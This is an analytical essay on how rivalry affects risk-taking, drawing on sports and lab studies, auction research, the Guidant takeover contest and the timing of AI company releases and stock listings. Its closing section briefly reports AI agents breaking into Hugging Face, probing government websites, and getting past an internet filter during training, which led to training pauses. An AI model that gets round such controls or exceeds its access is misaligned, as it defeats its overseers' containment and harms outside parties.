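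Neither effect was statistically significant unless To and colleagues included fixed effects for teams and years, which compare each team with its own usual behavior and remove league-wide changes. They are worth including because, if the teams with famous rivals happen to have cautious coaches, a simple comparison would make rivalry seem to reduce risk-taking. Comparing a team with itself also gives a better estimate of what the same coach would have done against another opponent. Even so, a result based on so few extra plays is less convincing when it depends on how the researchers set up the analysis.

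Coaches may also have strategic reasons to take more risks against rivals. Teams that know each other well can predict each other's usual plays, so surprise becomes more valuable. To and colleagues found that teams attempted more fake field goals against rivals, which fits this explanation. But risky plays did not succeed more often against rivals, so there is no sign that the extra attempts were especially well chosen.

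The rivalry effect on fourth down disappeared when a team was ahead by at least 14 points. Teams with that lead win 92 percent of games, so the result would make sense if coaches take extra risks only while a rival might still win. But To and colleagues ran this analysis as an exploratory check, and it showed no such pattern for two-point attempts.

Even if rivalry does make coaches bolder, it may make them better coaches. The economist David Romer argued in 2006 that teams go for it on fourth down too rarely. Suppose a team is two yards from the end zone. A short field goal is worth at most three points. A touchdown is worth six, plus an extra kick that almost always succeeds. If the team has the same 45.68 percent chance as in a two-point attempt, going for the touchdown yields an average of

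0.4568 × (6 + 0.99) ≈ 3.2 points.

If the attempt fails, the opponent also has to start from a bad position, two yards from its own end zone. A coach who kicks here against ordinary opponents but goes for it against a rival takes more risk because of the rivalry, and makes the better choice. The extra risk is excessive by the coach's usual standard, but that standard was too cautious.

### Cards against a rival's fan

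The second study by To and colleagues was a laboratory experiment at the University of Arizona, with 137 students in the final analysis. The researchers invited only students who had strong school spirit and felt a strong rivalry with Arizona State University, 59 percent of those screened. Each student played against an actor, who wore an Arizona State hat in the rival condition and a University of Colorado hat in the other. Arizona fans feel little rivalry toward Colorado. Before the game, the students spent five minutes writing about the relationship between their own university and their opponent's.

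The game used 32 face-down cards, of which 30 were gain cards and two were loss cards. Students turned over one card at a time and could stop whenever they liked. Each gain card added 10 points, but a loss card ended the round and wiped out that round's points. Students who faced the supposed Arizona State fan turned over an average of 80.97 cards in the four rounds that counted, or about 20 per round. The other students averaged 69.39, or about 17 per round.

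The groups played by the same rules for the same prize, so this is close to the comparison that defines an excessive risk. The main weakness is that the actor knew which hat they were wearing and might have behaved differently because of it. The essays may also have made feelings stronger than they would be in ordinary life.

To and colleagues rigged the game so that they could measure these choices. With a fair deck, most people who intended to turn over 20 cards would have hit a loss card first, and the researchers would not have learned how far those people had meant to go. In four of the five rounds, no loss card appeared until the fourth-to-last card. In the second round, one appeared almost immediately, to avoid suspicion, and the researchers left that round out of the results.

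#### The best number of cards

The students didn't know this, so it makes sense to judge their choices first by the rules they heard. The chance that the first *n* cards contain neither loss card is (32 − *n*)(31 − *n*)/992. Someone who plans to stop after *n* cards can therefore expect to score

10*n*(32 − *n*)(31 − *n*)/992.

| Cards turned over | Points if no loss card appears | Chance of no loss card | Expected score |
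|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 71% | 35 |
| 10 | 100 | 47% | 47 |
| 15 | 150 | 27% | 41 |
| 17 | 170 | 21% | 36 |
| 20 | 200 | 13% | 27 |
| 25 | 250 | 4% | 11 |

The best plan is to stop after 10 or 11 cards, which give the same expected score. When a player has 10 gain cards, 20 of the remaining 22 cards would add 10 points and two would lose 100, so the average gain from another card is zero. With 17 gain cards, another card has a 13-in-15 chance of gaining 10 points and a 2-in-15 chance of losing 170, an average loss of 14 points. By this measure both groups took too many cards, and the students facing a rival's fan took more.

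The rigged feedback makes this judgment less certain. In a fair game, a player would get through 17 cards in three rounds about once in a hundred tries. A student who had just done so could reasonably suspect that the loss cards came late, and so turn over more. The rigging may also have widened the gap between the groups. Students who were slightly bolder in the first round saw that more cards were safe, which could have encouraged them to turn over more in the next. The total over four rounds doesn't show how large the difference was before students saw any results.

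There was also a $1 prize for whoever scored more points over all the rounds. Trying to win it may call for different choices than trying to score a high average, since someone far behind needs a lucky round. But the students played first and didn't know what score they had to beat. Against an opponent who stops after 10 cards in each of five fair rounds, a player who always aims for 17 would finish ahead only about 35 percent of the time, and one who always aims for 20 about 21 percent. So the prize alone doesn't justify aiming that high. It could matter in combination with the rigging, because a student who thinks the loss cards come late should expect the opponent to score highly too. The prize was the same in both groups, so it can explain the difference between them only if students expected the rival's fan to be a stronger or bolder player.

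#### Heart rate and promotion focus

Facing a rival's fan raised arousal. The average heart rate in that group rose from 80.0 beats per minute at rest to 88.4, while in the other group it rose from 81.3 to 84.2. The first increase was larger by about five and a half beats per minute, several times the difference between human and computer opponents in Müller's auctions. Students facing a rival's fan also reported a stronger promotion focus, meaning a focus on achieving gains more than on avoiding losses. Both heart rate and promotion focus statistically mediated the effect of rivalry on the number of cards.

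Based on To and colleagues' coefficients, heart rate accounts for about 19 percent of the difference in cards and promotion focus for about 21 percent, leaving about 60 percent unexplained. Heart rate also accounted for only a small part of the change in behavior in Müller's auctions.

It is also unclear whether arousal and promotion focus led students to turn over more cards or resulted from doing so. Their hearts were monitored during the card game, and turning over a twentieth card with 190 points at stake may well make the heart beat faster. To and colleagues asked about promotion focus only after the game, which every student had won. Students who had turned over more cards had usually scored more, which may have made them more focused on success.

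The other bodily measures gave less support. Students' skin conductance was higher when they played against a rival's fan, but it did not predict how many cards they turned over. Testosterone and cortisol levels varied widely, with no significant results. To and colleagues suspect that the published literature overstates the effects of hormones because researchers are less likely to publish studies that find no effect.

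### More arousal without more risk

If arousal alone makes people take more risks, ordinary competition should do so too, though perhaps less than rivalry does. In *The Opposing Processes Model of Competition*, Hangen, Elliot and Jamieson (2016) randomly assigned 115 people to play a version of the same card game with or without competition. Those who competed were more aroused but did not take more risks on average.

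Hangen and colleagues found that competitors reacted in two different ways that were not visible in the average. Some showed a cardiovascular pattern that the researchers associate with challenge, in which people focus on succeeding. Others showed a pattern associated with threat, in which people focus on avoiding failure. Those with the challenge pattern took more risks. However, the researchers did not assign people to either state, so people who like risk may simply be more inclined to see a contest as a challenge.

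With about 57 people in each group, the experiment would very probably have detected an effect as large as To and colleagues found, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. The two results are compatible in any case. To and colleagues found more risk-taking against a rival than against another opponent, but they had no group that played without an opponent, while Hangen and colleagues compared competing with not competing. Perhaps competition arouses nearly everyone, and rivalry makes more of them pursue gains. The stronger promotion focus among the Arizona students fits this idea. But those students all identified strongly with their university, and people who care less, or who expect to lose, might become more cautious against a rival.

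An experimenter could test this by having people play the card game alone, against a stranger and against a rival, with a fair deck and the same reward for the same score. If arousal drives risk-taking, the most aroused players should turn over the most cards in every condition. If arousal only strengthens people's existing inclinations, more aroused players should turn over more cards if they feel challenged and fewer if they feel threatened.

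To and colleagues also expect rivalry to have less effect on risk-taking when people decide in advance or over a longer period, because they would probably be less aroused. They did not test this, and both of their studies concern quick decisions in the middle of a contest.

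## Large stakes, experienced bidders and company takeovers

Most experiments on competitive arousal involved students bidding a few euros or people shopping online. A chief executive who bids for a company risks far more money, usually has more experience and employs bankers and lawyers to check the numbers. These differences might protect the decision from competitive arousal. But executives often know their opponent well and spend mostly shareholders' money, which might weaken that protection.

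### Larger sums

According to the economist Bryan Caplan's theory of rational irrationality, people behave less irrationally when they have more to lose by it. McCarter and Winn (2019), in *The Rational Irrationality of Auction Fever*, tested this idea using auctions of Amazon gift cards, eBay auctions of consumer products and a laboratory experiment. In all three, auction fever became less likely as the stakes rose.

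McCarter and Winn define auction fever as irrationally bidding more than an item is worth to the bidder, which includes calm overbidding through carelessness. People probably compare prices more carefully before spending $500 than before spending $5, so overbidding could become rarer at higher stakes even if excitement affected bidders just as much.

Their earlier working paper, *When the Economics of a Decision Matters More than the Psychology* (McCarter and Winn, 2013), used a partly different set of studies. In auctions of animal art and gift cards, bidders who were willing to pay more overbid less often and by less. Where willingness to pay is measured by the limit a bidder states, higher stakes may not explain this result. Suppose two people would each actually pay $80 for a painting, but one states a limit of $50 and the other a limit of $80. If both bid $70, the first looks like a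 low-stakes bidder who got carried away, while the second appears to have stayed within the limit. People with high limits also have fewer occasions to exceed them, because they often win before the price gets that far.

In a laboratory experiment from the same paper, winners made up only 15.2 percent of overbidders, so most people who bid too much never had to pay. They still took a risk, because they did not know that somebody would outbid them. A low percentage is also to be expected because an auction has more losers than winners. If six people bid and all are equally likely to overbid, winners will make up about 17 percent of overbidders.

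Another experiment used penny auctions, in which everyone pays for each bid they place, even if they lose. Auction fever occurred in 12.7 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent in English auctions, where only the winner pays. The result fits the theory, although the two formats differ in other ways too. Within the penny auctions, however, people were more likely to exceed their limits on items they valued more highly. McCarter and Winn explain that one more bid costs little compared with a highly valued item. A takeover bidder can reason the same way, since adding a dollar to an offer of $73 a share raises the price by only 1.4 percent.

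Higher stakes also seem to make people think harder. For *Bidding Behavior and Decision Costs in Field Experiments*, List and Lucking-Reiley (2000) sold nearly $10,000 worth of sports cards in sealed-bid auctions. Bidding on $70 cards was closer to the strategic behavior that theory predicts than bidding on $3 cards. But bidders in a sealed-bid auction can't respond to each other's bids, so the experiment tested calculation more than self-control in a bidding war.

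The coin-jar auctions measured the effect of arousal at two levels of stakes. The arousing task raised the final price of the small jar by €0.46, or 19.4 percent of its value, and that of the large jar by €0.96, or 8.1 percent. The increase in euros was about twice as large for the large jar, even though it was a much smaller share of the jar's value. In a takeover, even a 1 percent increase in a $27 billion price costs the buyer $270 million.

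Adam and colleagues found no significant interaction between arousal and stakes, either for individual bids (p = 0.38) or for final prices (p = 0.93). They measured bids and prices in standard deviations, so they were testing whether arousal had a similar effect relative to the usual spread for each jar. The result therefore does not show that arousal adds a constant percentage to bids or prices.

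Both jars were also worth far too little to predict how much arousal would add to the price of a company. If arousal always added 8.1 percent, it would add €810 million to the price of a €10 billion company. If the added amount instead doubled each time the value quintupled, as it roughly did between the two jars, arousal would add only about €6,700. Results from two jars aren't enough to show which forecast is better.

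The theory of rational irrationality also makes a different prediction when the person deciding does not bear the whole cost. If an executive owns 0.1 percent of a company that overpays by $270 million, their share of the loss is $270,000. The prestige of a large acquisition may be worth more to them than that.

### Practice and feedback

Experience reduces overbidding in common-value auctions. Bennett and colleagues describe an experiment by Garvin and Kagel in which beginners often suffered from the winner's curse at first, but learned to avoid it from their own results and by watching others lose money. Lind and Plott found that the winner's curse was smaller among experienced bidders but still persisted.

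Experienced sports card bidders likewise behaved more strategically in List and Lucking-Reiley's auctions. Practice may have taught them the rules without making them calmer. Someone can learn to bid less than her own estimate and still bid too much when a particular opponent provokes her.

Executives also get worse feedback than laboratory participants, who may play dozens of rounds and see the result of each within seconds. A chief executive may make only a few large acquisitions, wait years to learn how each turned out, and never find out what would have happened without it.

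### The contest for Guidant

In January 2006, Boston Scientific and Johnson & Johnson (J&J) competed to buy Guidant, an American maker of pacemakers and defibrillators. *When Winning Is Everything* (Malhotra, Ku and Murnighan, 2008) uses the contest as its example of competitive arousal in business. The fullest account cited here is Tully's 2006 *Fortune* article, *The (second) worst deal ever*.

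The two bidders were old enemies. They competed in stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open, and J&J had tried to buy Boston Scientific in the mid-1990s but was refused. According to Boston Scientific's chairman, Pete Nicholas, J&J responded with a barrage of lawsuits, and "after that it was all-out warfare".

J&J first agreed to buy Guidant in December 2004. In the following months, a 21-year-old man died when his Guidant defibrillator short-circuited, and it came out that the company had known about the defect for three years without warning doctors. Guidant recalled 290,000 devices, its share price fell from the mid-$70s to the mid-$50s, and J&J negotiated a lower price. Boston Scientific then made a rival offer.

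| Date | Bidder | Offer per share |
|---|---|---|
| December 2004 | J&J | $76, which Guidant accepted |
| November 15, 2005 | J&J | $63, which Guidant accepted after the recalls |
| December 5, 2005 | Boston Scientific | $72, announced as an intention |
| January 8, 2006 | Boston Scientific | $72, as a formal offer |
| January 11 | J&J | $68 |
| January 12 | Boston Scientific | $73 |
| By January 15 | J&J | $71 |
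| January 17 | Boston Scientific | $80 |

Guidant's board kept supporting J&J's lower offers. It wanted a deal that regulators would approve quickly, but it was also trying to raise the price. A former director told Tully that "we wanted to keep Boston bidding as long as possible". On January 15, Boston Scientific's chief financial officer, Larry Best, told colleagues that they needed a bid "that ends this", and proposed $80. J&J had a week to respond but made no further offer.

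Boston Scientific also accepted more risk in the terms of the deal. It could not withdraw if the regulator made expensive demands, or if more of Guidant's products failed. If its own share price fell, it had to give Guidant's shareholders extra shares.

#### Excitement or calculation

The contest had all three triggers of competitive arousal: a hated rival, offers only days apart, and investors and journalists watching. But nobody measured the executives' arousal, and most of the people Tully interviewed would not speak on the record. He was also writing after Boston Scientific's shares had collapsed, when it was easy to remember the bidding as reckless.

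A calm bidder could have had reasons to offer $80. Guidant's board had just preferred J&J's $71 to Boston Scientific's $73, so another small increase might have failed too. Boston Scientific also needed a new source of growth, because one stent produced more than 60 percent of its operating profit in a market growing by only 5 or 6 percent a year. Its executives had been interested in Guidant since the early 1990s, long before this contest.

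Keeping Guidant away from J&J could also have been worth money to Boston Scientific. *Value-Maximizing Managers, Value-Increasing Mergers and Overbidding* sets out a model in which a company can rationally "overpay" for a target if it would be harmed by a competitor buying that target. Suppose Guidant was worth $24 billion to Boston Scientific, and losing it to J&J would have cost Boston Scientific $4 billion in future profits. Any price below $28 billion would then have left Boston Scientific better off than losing. An executive who calculates this way wants to beat the rival because of what the rival would do with the target, not for the sake of winning.

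J&J's decision to stop bidding is evidence that the final price was high. Its managers had projected Guidant's profits for five to seven years under the most optimistic assumptions and still couldn't justify more than $71. Guidant may have been worth more to Boston Scientific, which had different products and needs. But J&J stopped even though it also faced a rival and the same deadline, so rivalry and deadlines don't inevitably lead a company to overbid.

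Boston Scientific raised its formal offer by 11 percent in nine days. It can't have concluded from J&J's bids that Guidant was worth more than it had thought, because they were all lower than what it had already offered. It could learn from them only what it might take to win. Tully doesn't report what limit, if any, Boston Scientific's executives had set, so we can't tell whether they had been prepared to pay $80 from the beginning or their limit rose during the contest.

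Outsiders also approved of the deal. Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises shareholders on how to vote, supported it, and at least 13 analysts praised it. On average, the analysts expected Boston Scientific's shares to reach $36. Since they were not competing with J&J, excitement about beating it can't easily explain their mistake. A simpler explanation is that they were too optimistic about Guidant, as Boston Scientific's executives may also have been.

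#### The aftermath

In June 2006, Boston Scientific issued recalls or warnings for almost 50,000 Guidant devices. By late September, Boston Scientific's shares had fallen 46 percent, to about $15, since it announced its bid, and Guidant's operations were making no profit. Tully cites an estimate that even if Guidant's profits returned to their 2005 level, they would still have to grow by 22 percent a year for 15 years to give Boston Scientific a 9 percent return. J&J had received a $705 million breakup fee.

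A Citigroup analyst compared the purchase to a house whose owners keep spending money on it because they have already spent so much. This pattern, called escalation of commitment, doesn't explain the $80 bid well, because by January Boston Scientific had put only weeks of work and some fees into the contest, which was little compared with the price of Guidant. Escalation could better explain the company's spending on Guidant after the purchase, although repairing a business it now owned also made sense.

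Boston Scientific later recovered, and Baeza, Fæste and colleagues, of the Boston Consulting Group, include it in a collection of successful turnarounds. Neither the recovery nor the collapse in its share price shows whether $80 was a good price, because that depends on how the company would have done if it had lost the bidding for Guidant.

### Winners and losers of close takeover contests

In *Winning by Losing*, a 2012 working paper revised in 2016, Malmendier, Moretti and Peters estimated this by comparing winning bidders with losing ones. They collected 112 contests between 1985 and 2012 in which at least two companies bid for the same target at the same time. Their main analysis used the longer half of these contests, which lasted from six months to over two years. Bidders in these longer contests often raised their offers several times, which suggests they were evenly matched.

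They calculated how much each bidder's shares gained or lost compared with the stock market:

abnormal return = (1 + *r*₁)(1 + *r*₂)…(1 + *r*ₜ) − (1 + *m*₁)(1 + *m*₂)…(1 + *m*ₜ),

where *r* is the return on the bidder's shares in each period and *m* is the market's return. If the market rises 20 percent over three years, a winner whose shares rise 10 percent has an abnormal return of −10 percent. A loser whose shares rise 34 percent has an abnormal return of 14 percent, so the winner is 24 points behind.

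That was also the average gap in the long contests. The shares of winners and losers had moved closely together for three years before the bidding, but three years after the merger the winners' shares were 24 percent behind. The estimated effect of winning was negative in 66 percent of the mergers but varied widely. A quarter of winners were at least 68 percent behind, and another quarter were at least 13 percent ahead.

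This is strong evidence that the average winner's shareholders would have been better off if their company had lost. Even if winners had wasted the whole premium they paid over the target's earlier market value, that would explain less than half of the 24 percent gap, because the premium averaged about 10 percent of the winner's own market value. This assumes that the target's earlier market value was about right. Some of the rest of the gap may come from debt, since winners' net debt rose from 12 to 20 percent of their market value while losers' stayed about the same.

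Losing may also have brought direct benefits, such as J&J's breakup fee. Winners did not do significantly worse than the market, and the losers' shares jumped soon after the contests ended. Malmendier and colleagues doubt that such benefits distort their estimate, partly because companies that fight for months evidently prefer to win. But that argument assumes the bidders judged their own interests correctly, and the result gives reason to doubt that.

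#### Why the winners fell behind

Malmendier and colleagues didn't measure arousal, and their evidence about its role is mixed. Winners did no worse in contests with three or more bidders than in those with two. This result, like Podwol and Schneider's from DVD auctions, weakens the idea that more bidders lead to more overbidding, but it doesn't weaken the competitive arousal model. The contests lasted almost 13 months on average, far longer than anyone stays aroused, although executives may have been aroused when deciding on particular offers.

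Hostile bidders, who bid against the wishes of the target's management, did an estimated 116 points worse than friendly ones. This is weak evidence that anger led to worse results, because only ten of the 119 bids in the long contests were hostile. It also provides little evidence about rivalry between bidders, because the hostility was between a bidder and its target.

The effect also seems to have disappeared over time. Winners fell an estimated 55 percent behind before 2000 but finished 14 percent ahead in later contests, a lead that could easily be due to chance. Hostile bids had become much rarer by then, which may explain part of the change. If rivalry and time pressure were the main cause, they should still have harmed winners after 2000, unless companies had become better at controlling them.

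Overconfidence is another explanation. An overconfident executive may also be excited, but would overpay even when calm. Managers who overestimate their company's value prefer to pay in cash because they consider its shares undervalued. Winners that paid entirely in cash fell 56 percent behind, compared with 20 percent for those that paid at least partly in shares. The difference is in the expected direction but isn't statistically significant (p = 0.15).

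de Bodt, Cousin and Roll (2018), in *Empirical Evidence of Overbidding in M&A Contests*, used a different test, based on a condition that any profit-maximizing bidder has to meet. They also found overbidding, and linked it to conflicts of interest between managers and shareholders. There was some indirect evidence of the winner's curse as well. A manager who wants to run a larger company can calmly pay too much for one, because the shareholders bear most of the cost.

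*Acquisition Experience and the Winner’s Curse in Corporate Acquisitions* (2023) compared winners with losers in contested American takeovers from 1980 to 2020 and found no evidence that experience with acquisitions reduced the winner's curse. Executives may find it hard to learn from experience because results vary. If each contested takeover has a 34 percent chance of turning out better than losing the contest would have, an executive who wins three has a 71 percent chance of at least one success, which may be the takeover the executive remembers.

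### Chief executives and their rivals' awards

Rivalry can also affect acquisitions when nobody else is bidding. In *Ripple Effects of CEO Awards*, Shi, Zhang and Hoskisson (2017) studied what chief executives did after a competitor won an award from a major business publication. They argue that an executive who sees a competitor become a celebrity feels a loss of status, and that a large acquisition is a quick way to attract attention.

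The executives who missed out made more acquisitions after the award than before. Rice Business' *Failing To Win Awards Can Drive CEOs To Risky Decisions*, a summary from the business school of two of the researchers, reports that the increase in the number of acquisitions was 8.2 percent greater than at comparable companies, and the increase in their total value was 70.9 percent greater. The effect was stronger among executives who had been likely to win an award.

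Investors also reacted less favorably to acquisitions these executives announced after the award than to those announced before it. This is weak evidence of overpayment, because Malmendier and colleagues found that investors' initial reactions didn't predict how well the winners of takeover contests later did. The acquisitions may also have been a sensible response to a stronger competitor, since publications tend to give awards to people whose companies are doing well.

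Bodily arousal is unlikely to explain the additional acquisitions. In most cases, the researchers compared the four years before an award with the four years after it, and envy or a wish for recognition could last that long. They did not measure the executives' emotions, but the study supports a motive related to status, which can influence an executive without a deadline or an opponent in the same auction.

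Risks that executives take for status don't always harm shareholders. *Competing with Superstars* (2016) found that after a chief executive won an award, competing companies took more risks, innovated more and had better operating results. Their shares also did well, especially if their own chief executive worked near the winner or had not won an award. These results are compatible with those of Shi and colleagues if the executives who missed out made worse acquisitions but also worked harder at improving their existing businesses.

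## How AI companies have timed releases against named competitors

When an AI company releases a model, outsiders usually see only the release date. To show that the company hurried because of a competitor, they would also have to know when it first meant to release the model and what work it skipped to finish sooner. In a takeover contest, by contrast, both sides publish their offers, so anyone can see who raised a bid, when and by how much.

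The public learns about plans to time a release against a competitor from company statements, from documents such as securities filings, and from insiders who talk to journalists anonymously. Company statements tend to present the company favorably. Filings deserve somewhat more trust because a false statement in one can lead to lawsuits. Anonymous insiders can reveal what a company would rather hide, but readers can't tell how much these people saw or whether they hold a grudge.

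### The launch of ChatGPT

ChatGPT is the best-documented case of a hurried release. The account, in Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), relies mostly on unnamed sources.

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research until late 2020, when he left with several colleagues to found Anthropic. Anthropic later said it had a first version of its chatbot, Claude, by early 2022 but chose to do safety research instead of releasing it. At OpenAI, some employees were working on a "super-assistant", and co-founder John Schulman was separately developing a chat interface. According to four people, OpenAI's leaders at one point considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, together with the language model GPT-4.

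In mid-November 2022, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, heard rumors about Anthropic's chatbot. He told employees to get a competing product ready as quickly as possible. One of them recalled the message as "we got to ship this in two weeks". OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30.

If OpenAI would otherwise have launched ChatGPT in March 2023, the rumors brought the launch forward by three to four months. But March was only a date that OpenAI had considered, and it might have changed its plans for other reasons. The sources were also recalling these events three and a half years later, after ChatGPT had become famous and the two companies had become bitter rivals. The story is more credible because four people agree on it, but colleagues who have often told each other the same story may come to remember it the same way.

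Reuters doesn't report whether OpenAI cut any safety work. Two weeks is very little time to test a new product, but employees had already been working on the assistant and the chat interface. Because OpenAI launched before GPT-4 was available, people got a chatbot sooner, but a less capable one than they might have got in March. Whether launching early increased the risk depends on what OpenAI would have done with the extra months, which is unclear from the account.

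Anthropic released Claude a few months after ChatGPT, so OpenAI could probably have taken several more weeks and still beaten Anthropic to launch. Altman couldn't know this in November, since he had only rumors to go on. Anthropic's caution didn't slow OpenAI down, because the existence of an unreleased chatbot was enough to make OpenAI hurry.

Being first turned out to be very valuable. ChatGPT became the fastest-growing consumer application in history, and Anthropic spent about three years catching up. Anyone who foresaw even a small chance of this would have had a good financial reason to launch quickly, with or without a personal rival. But OpenAI's leaders had considered waiting until March, which suggests they didn't expect an earlier launch to be worth so much until they heard about Claude.

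A competitor's success has also changed what the companies work on. Three people told Reuters that around late 2024 Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, after he saw OpenAI's early success with them. After Anthropic released a powerful update to its programming tool, Claude Code, in late 2025, OpenAI put more resources into its own, Codex. These changes took months and probably reflect what customers wanted, so they are weaker evidence of haste than the order to release a chatbot in two weeks.

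### Two shared release days in 2026

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI launched Frontier, a platform for businesses to build and manage AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Anthropic released its model Opus 4.6 a few hours later (Tech Brew, 2026). Less than an hour after that, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a new version of its programming model.

Nobody can train and test a model in an hour, so OpenAI must have had GPT-5.3-Codex ready, or nearly so, before Opus 4.6 came out. OpenAI may have already planned to release it that day, or may have held it until Anthropic released its model. In either case, Anthropic's launch would not have reduced OpenAI's testing time. It could have done so only if OpenAI had learned the date well in advance and shortened its own schedule to match, and the release times can't rule that out.

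OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) says the company is treating the model as having "High" capability in cybersecurity as a precaution. It was the first OpenAI launch to be treated this way. OpenAI therefore probably didn't skip the risk assessment to keep up with Anthropic, but the classification doesn't show whether the testers had as much time as they wanted.

On September 22, Anthropic and OpenAI again released models on the same day, bringing out cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other (Nolan, 2026, *What AI slowdown?*). Ten days earlier, Amodei had published an essay calling for slower AI development. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models*, wrote, "I thought we were supposed to be slowing down the frontier."

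Amodei wanted to slow the development of more capable models, so selling existing capabilities for less wouldn't conflict with the essay. But Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 5.5, was more capable as well as cheaper. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models on a set of benchmarks, gave it 58 points in September 2026, while the leading models had scored 53 earlier that month. Anthropic must have begun developing it well before the essay appeared, however, so the release is weak evidence about whether the company slowed its later work.

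CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026) reports that, in the documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. The warning is in a legal document, but it describes a possibility and doesn't mention any particular release. Companies about to list their shares commonly disclose a long list of possible problems.

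### How often releases would coincide by chance

Two shared release days in a year look like a pattern, but companies that release many products will sometimes pick the same day by accident. Suppose two companies each release something on eight of a year's 250 working days and choose their days independently. That makes 8 × 8 = 64 pairs of releases, and each pair has a 1-in-250 chance of falling on the same day. The expected number of shared days is therefore

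64 / 250 ≈ 0.26 a year.

Two releases are within two working days of each other if one falls on any of the five working days centered on the other. The expected number of such pairs is therefore about five times the expected number of same-day pairs, or 1.3 a year.

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released products on the same day at least twice, and two days apart at least once more. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on Tuesday, September 1, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model* (September 2026). Two days later, OpenAI began rolling out its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026).

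The table shows how likely such timing would be by chance if each company released something on 8, 12 or 16 days a year. The last column is approximate.

| Release days per company | Expected shared days | Chance of at least two shared days | Expected pairs within two working days | Chance of at least three such pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.26 | 2% | 1.3 | 14% |
| 12 | 0.58 | 11% | 2.9 | 55% |
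| 16 | 1.02 | 27% | 5.1 | 88% |

Each company probably has more than eight release days a year. Anthropic released models on September 1, September 22 and November 9, an average of one every five weeks, counting only its best-known models. Two shared days would be quite surprising with eight release days each, but with 12 each, chance would produce them in about one year out of nine. It would also produce three releases within two working days of each other in more than half of all years.

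Companies also don't choose release days at random. If both companies avoided Mondays and Fridays, they would have only about 150 days to choose from, and the chance of two shared days with eight releases each would rise from 2 to 6 percent. Both may also release models before the same conference, or in response to the same new model from Google. Their releases would then coincide more often than they would by chance, even if the companies ignored each other.

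Selective attention adds to the problem. Journalists write about two rivals releasing models within hours of each other, but not about weeks when only one of them releases anything. They also have many pairs of companies to choose from, since even five companies form ten pairs. In a year with eight releases each, those five would produce about 2.6 same-day pairs of releases by chance.

A prediction made before the shared day in September avoids this problem. In the Reuters article, published on June 11, 2026, Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI benchmarking company Arena, said that a release by either Anthropic or OpenAI would lead people to bet on a release by the other "soon". With eight releases each per year, the chance of at least one shared day between June 11 and the end of November was about 11 percent.

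That supports his prediction a little, but "soon" could mean more than the same day. If it means within ten working days, a company with eight releases a year would follow a competitor's release about 28 percent of the time by chance, and one with 12 releases about 39 percent of the time. To test the prediction properly, someone would have to decide in advance what counts as a release and how many days count as "soon", then record every release by both companies.

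Release dates are useful for detecting companies that try to spoil each other's publicity, but much less useful for detecting a company that cuts its work short because it has heard what a competitor is planning. Even a complete list of dates would miss the clearest case of this. ChatGPT came out months before Claude, so the two launches wouldn't count as close, although insiders say that one caused the other. To detect such cases, researchers would need the company's schedules from before and after it heard the rumor.

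### The race to list shares

Anthropic and OpenAI also raced to sell shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO). Reuters reports that as recently as May 2026, many advisers expected OpenAI to start the process first. Two unnamed people said OpenAI had told some investors it aimed to list as early as September. On June 1, Anthropic announced that it had filed confidentially with US regulators. OpenAI followed a week later. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed first, but Reuters gives the dates of the announcements and was writing only days after them.

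Going public first offered advantages. Investors would compare the second company with the first, and the first could influence how AI companies report their finances. Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a partner such as Amazon, and $20 goes to the partner, Anthropic reports $100 in revenue, whereas OpenAI's method would give $80. In the Reuters article in The Indian Express, the analyst Gil Luria suggests that the chance to set the standard was one reason for Anthropic to list first.

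The same article has the most direct evidence that OpenAI hurried. Three unnamed people said Altman clashed with his chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, over whether OpenAI could meet the obligations of a public company on such a short schedule. They said he told her to figure it out or find bankers and lawyers who could. After Anthropic's filing, Altman said publicly that he didn't want to rush. Another unnamed person said Friar had since told advisers that the leadership agreed on the timing.

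But OpenAI then gave up on listing first. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic's 5 Biggest Rivals* (2026) reports that in September Altman called a 2026 listing "ill-advised". Anthropic went ahead and priced its shares at $83 on November 18, above its planned range of $70 to $78. It raised $81 billion, according to WFTV's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), and OpenAI was not planning to list until the following year.

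OpenAI may have had commercial reasons to wait. Asianet Newsable cites figures that put OpenAI's third-quarter sales at $10 billion and Anthropic's at $17 billion, so investors could have compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic. Anthropic needed money whether or not OpenAI was listing, because it had already committed to spending $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure, $70 billion of it within a year.

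The race shows that a company can speed up in response to a competitor and change its mind a few months later. It concerned accounts and legal obligations, so it is not evidence that either company shortened the testing of a model. The pressure continued, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* (2026) describes the successful offering as a reason for OpenAI to proceed quickly with its own.

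### Pauses and delays

AI companies have also slowed down while their competitors were close behind. OpenAI did so several times in late summer 2026, after some of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. In its September 2026 statement *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that for two weeks it paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until August 28.

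On September 20, an agent in training got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI responded by stopping that training run and announcing a pause in all other training of its most capable models that involved tool use. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (September 2026), instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

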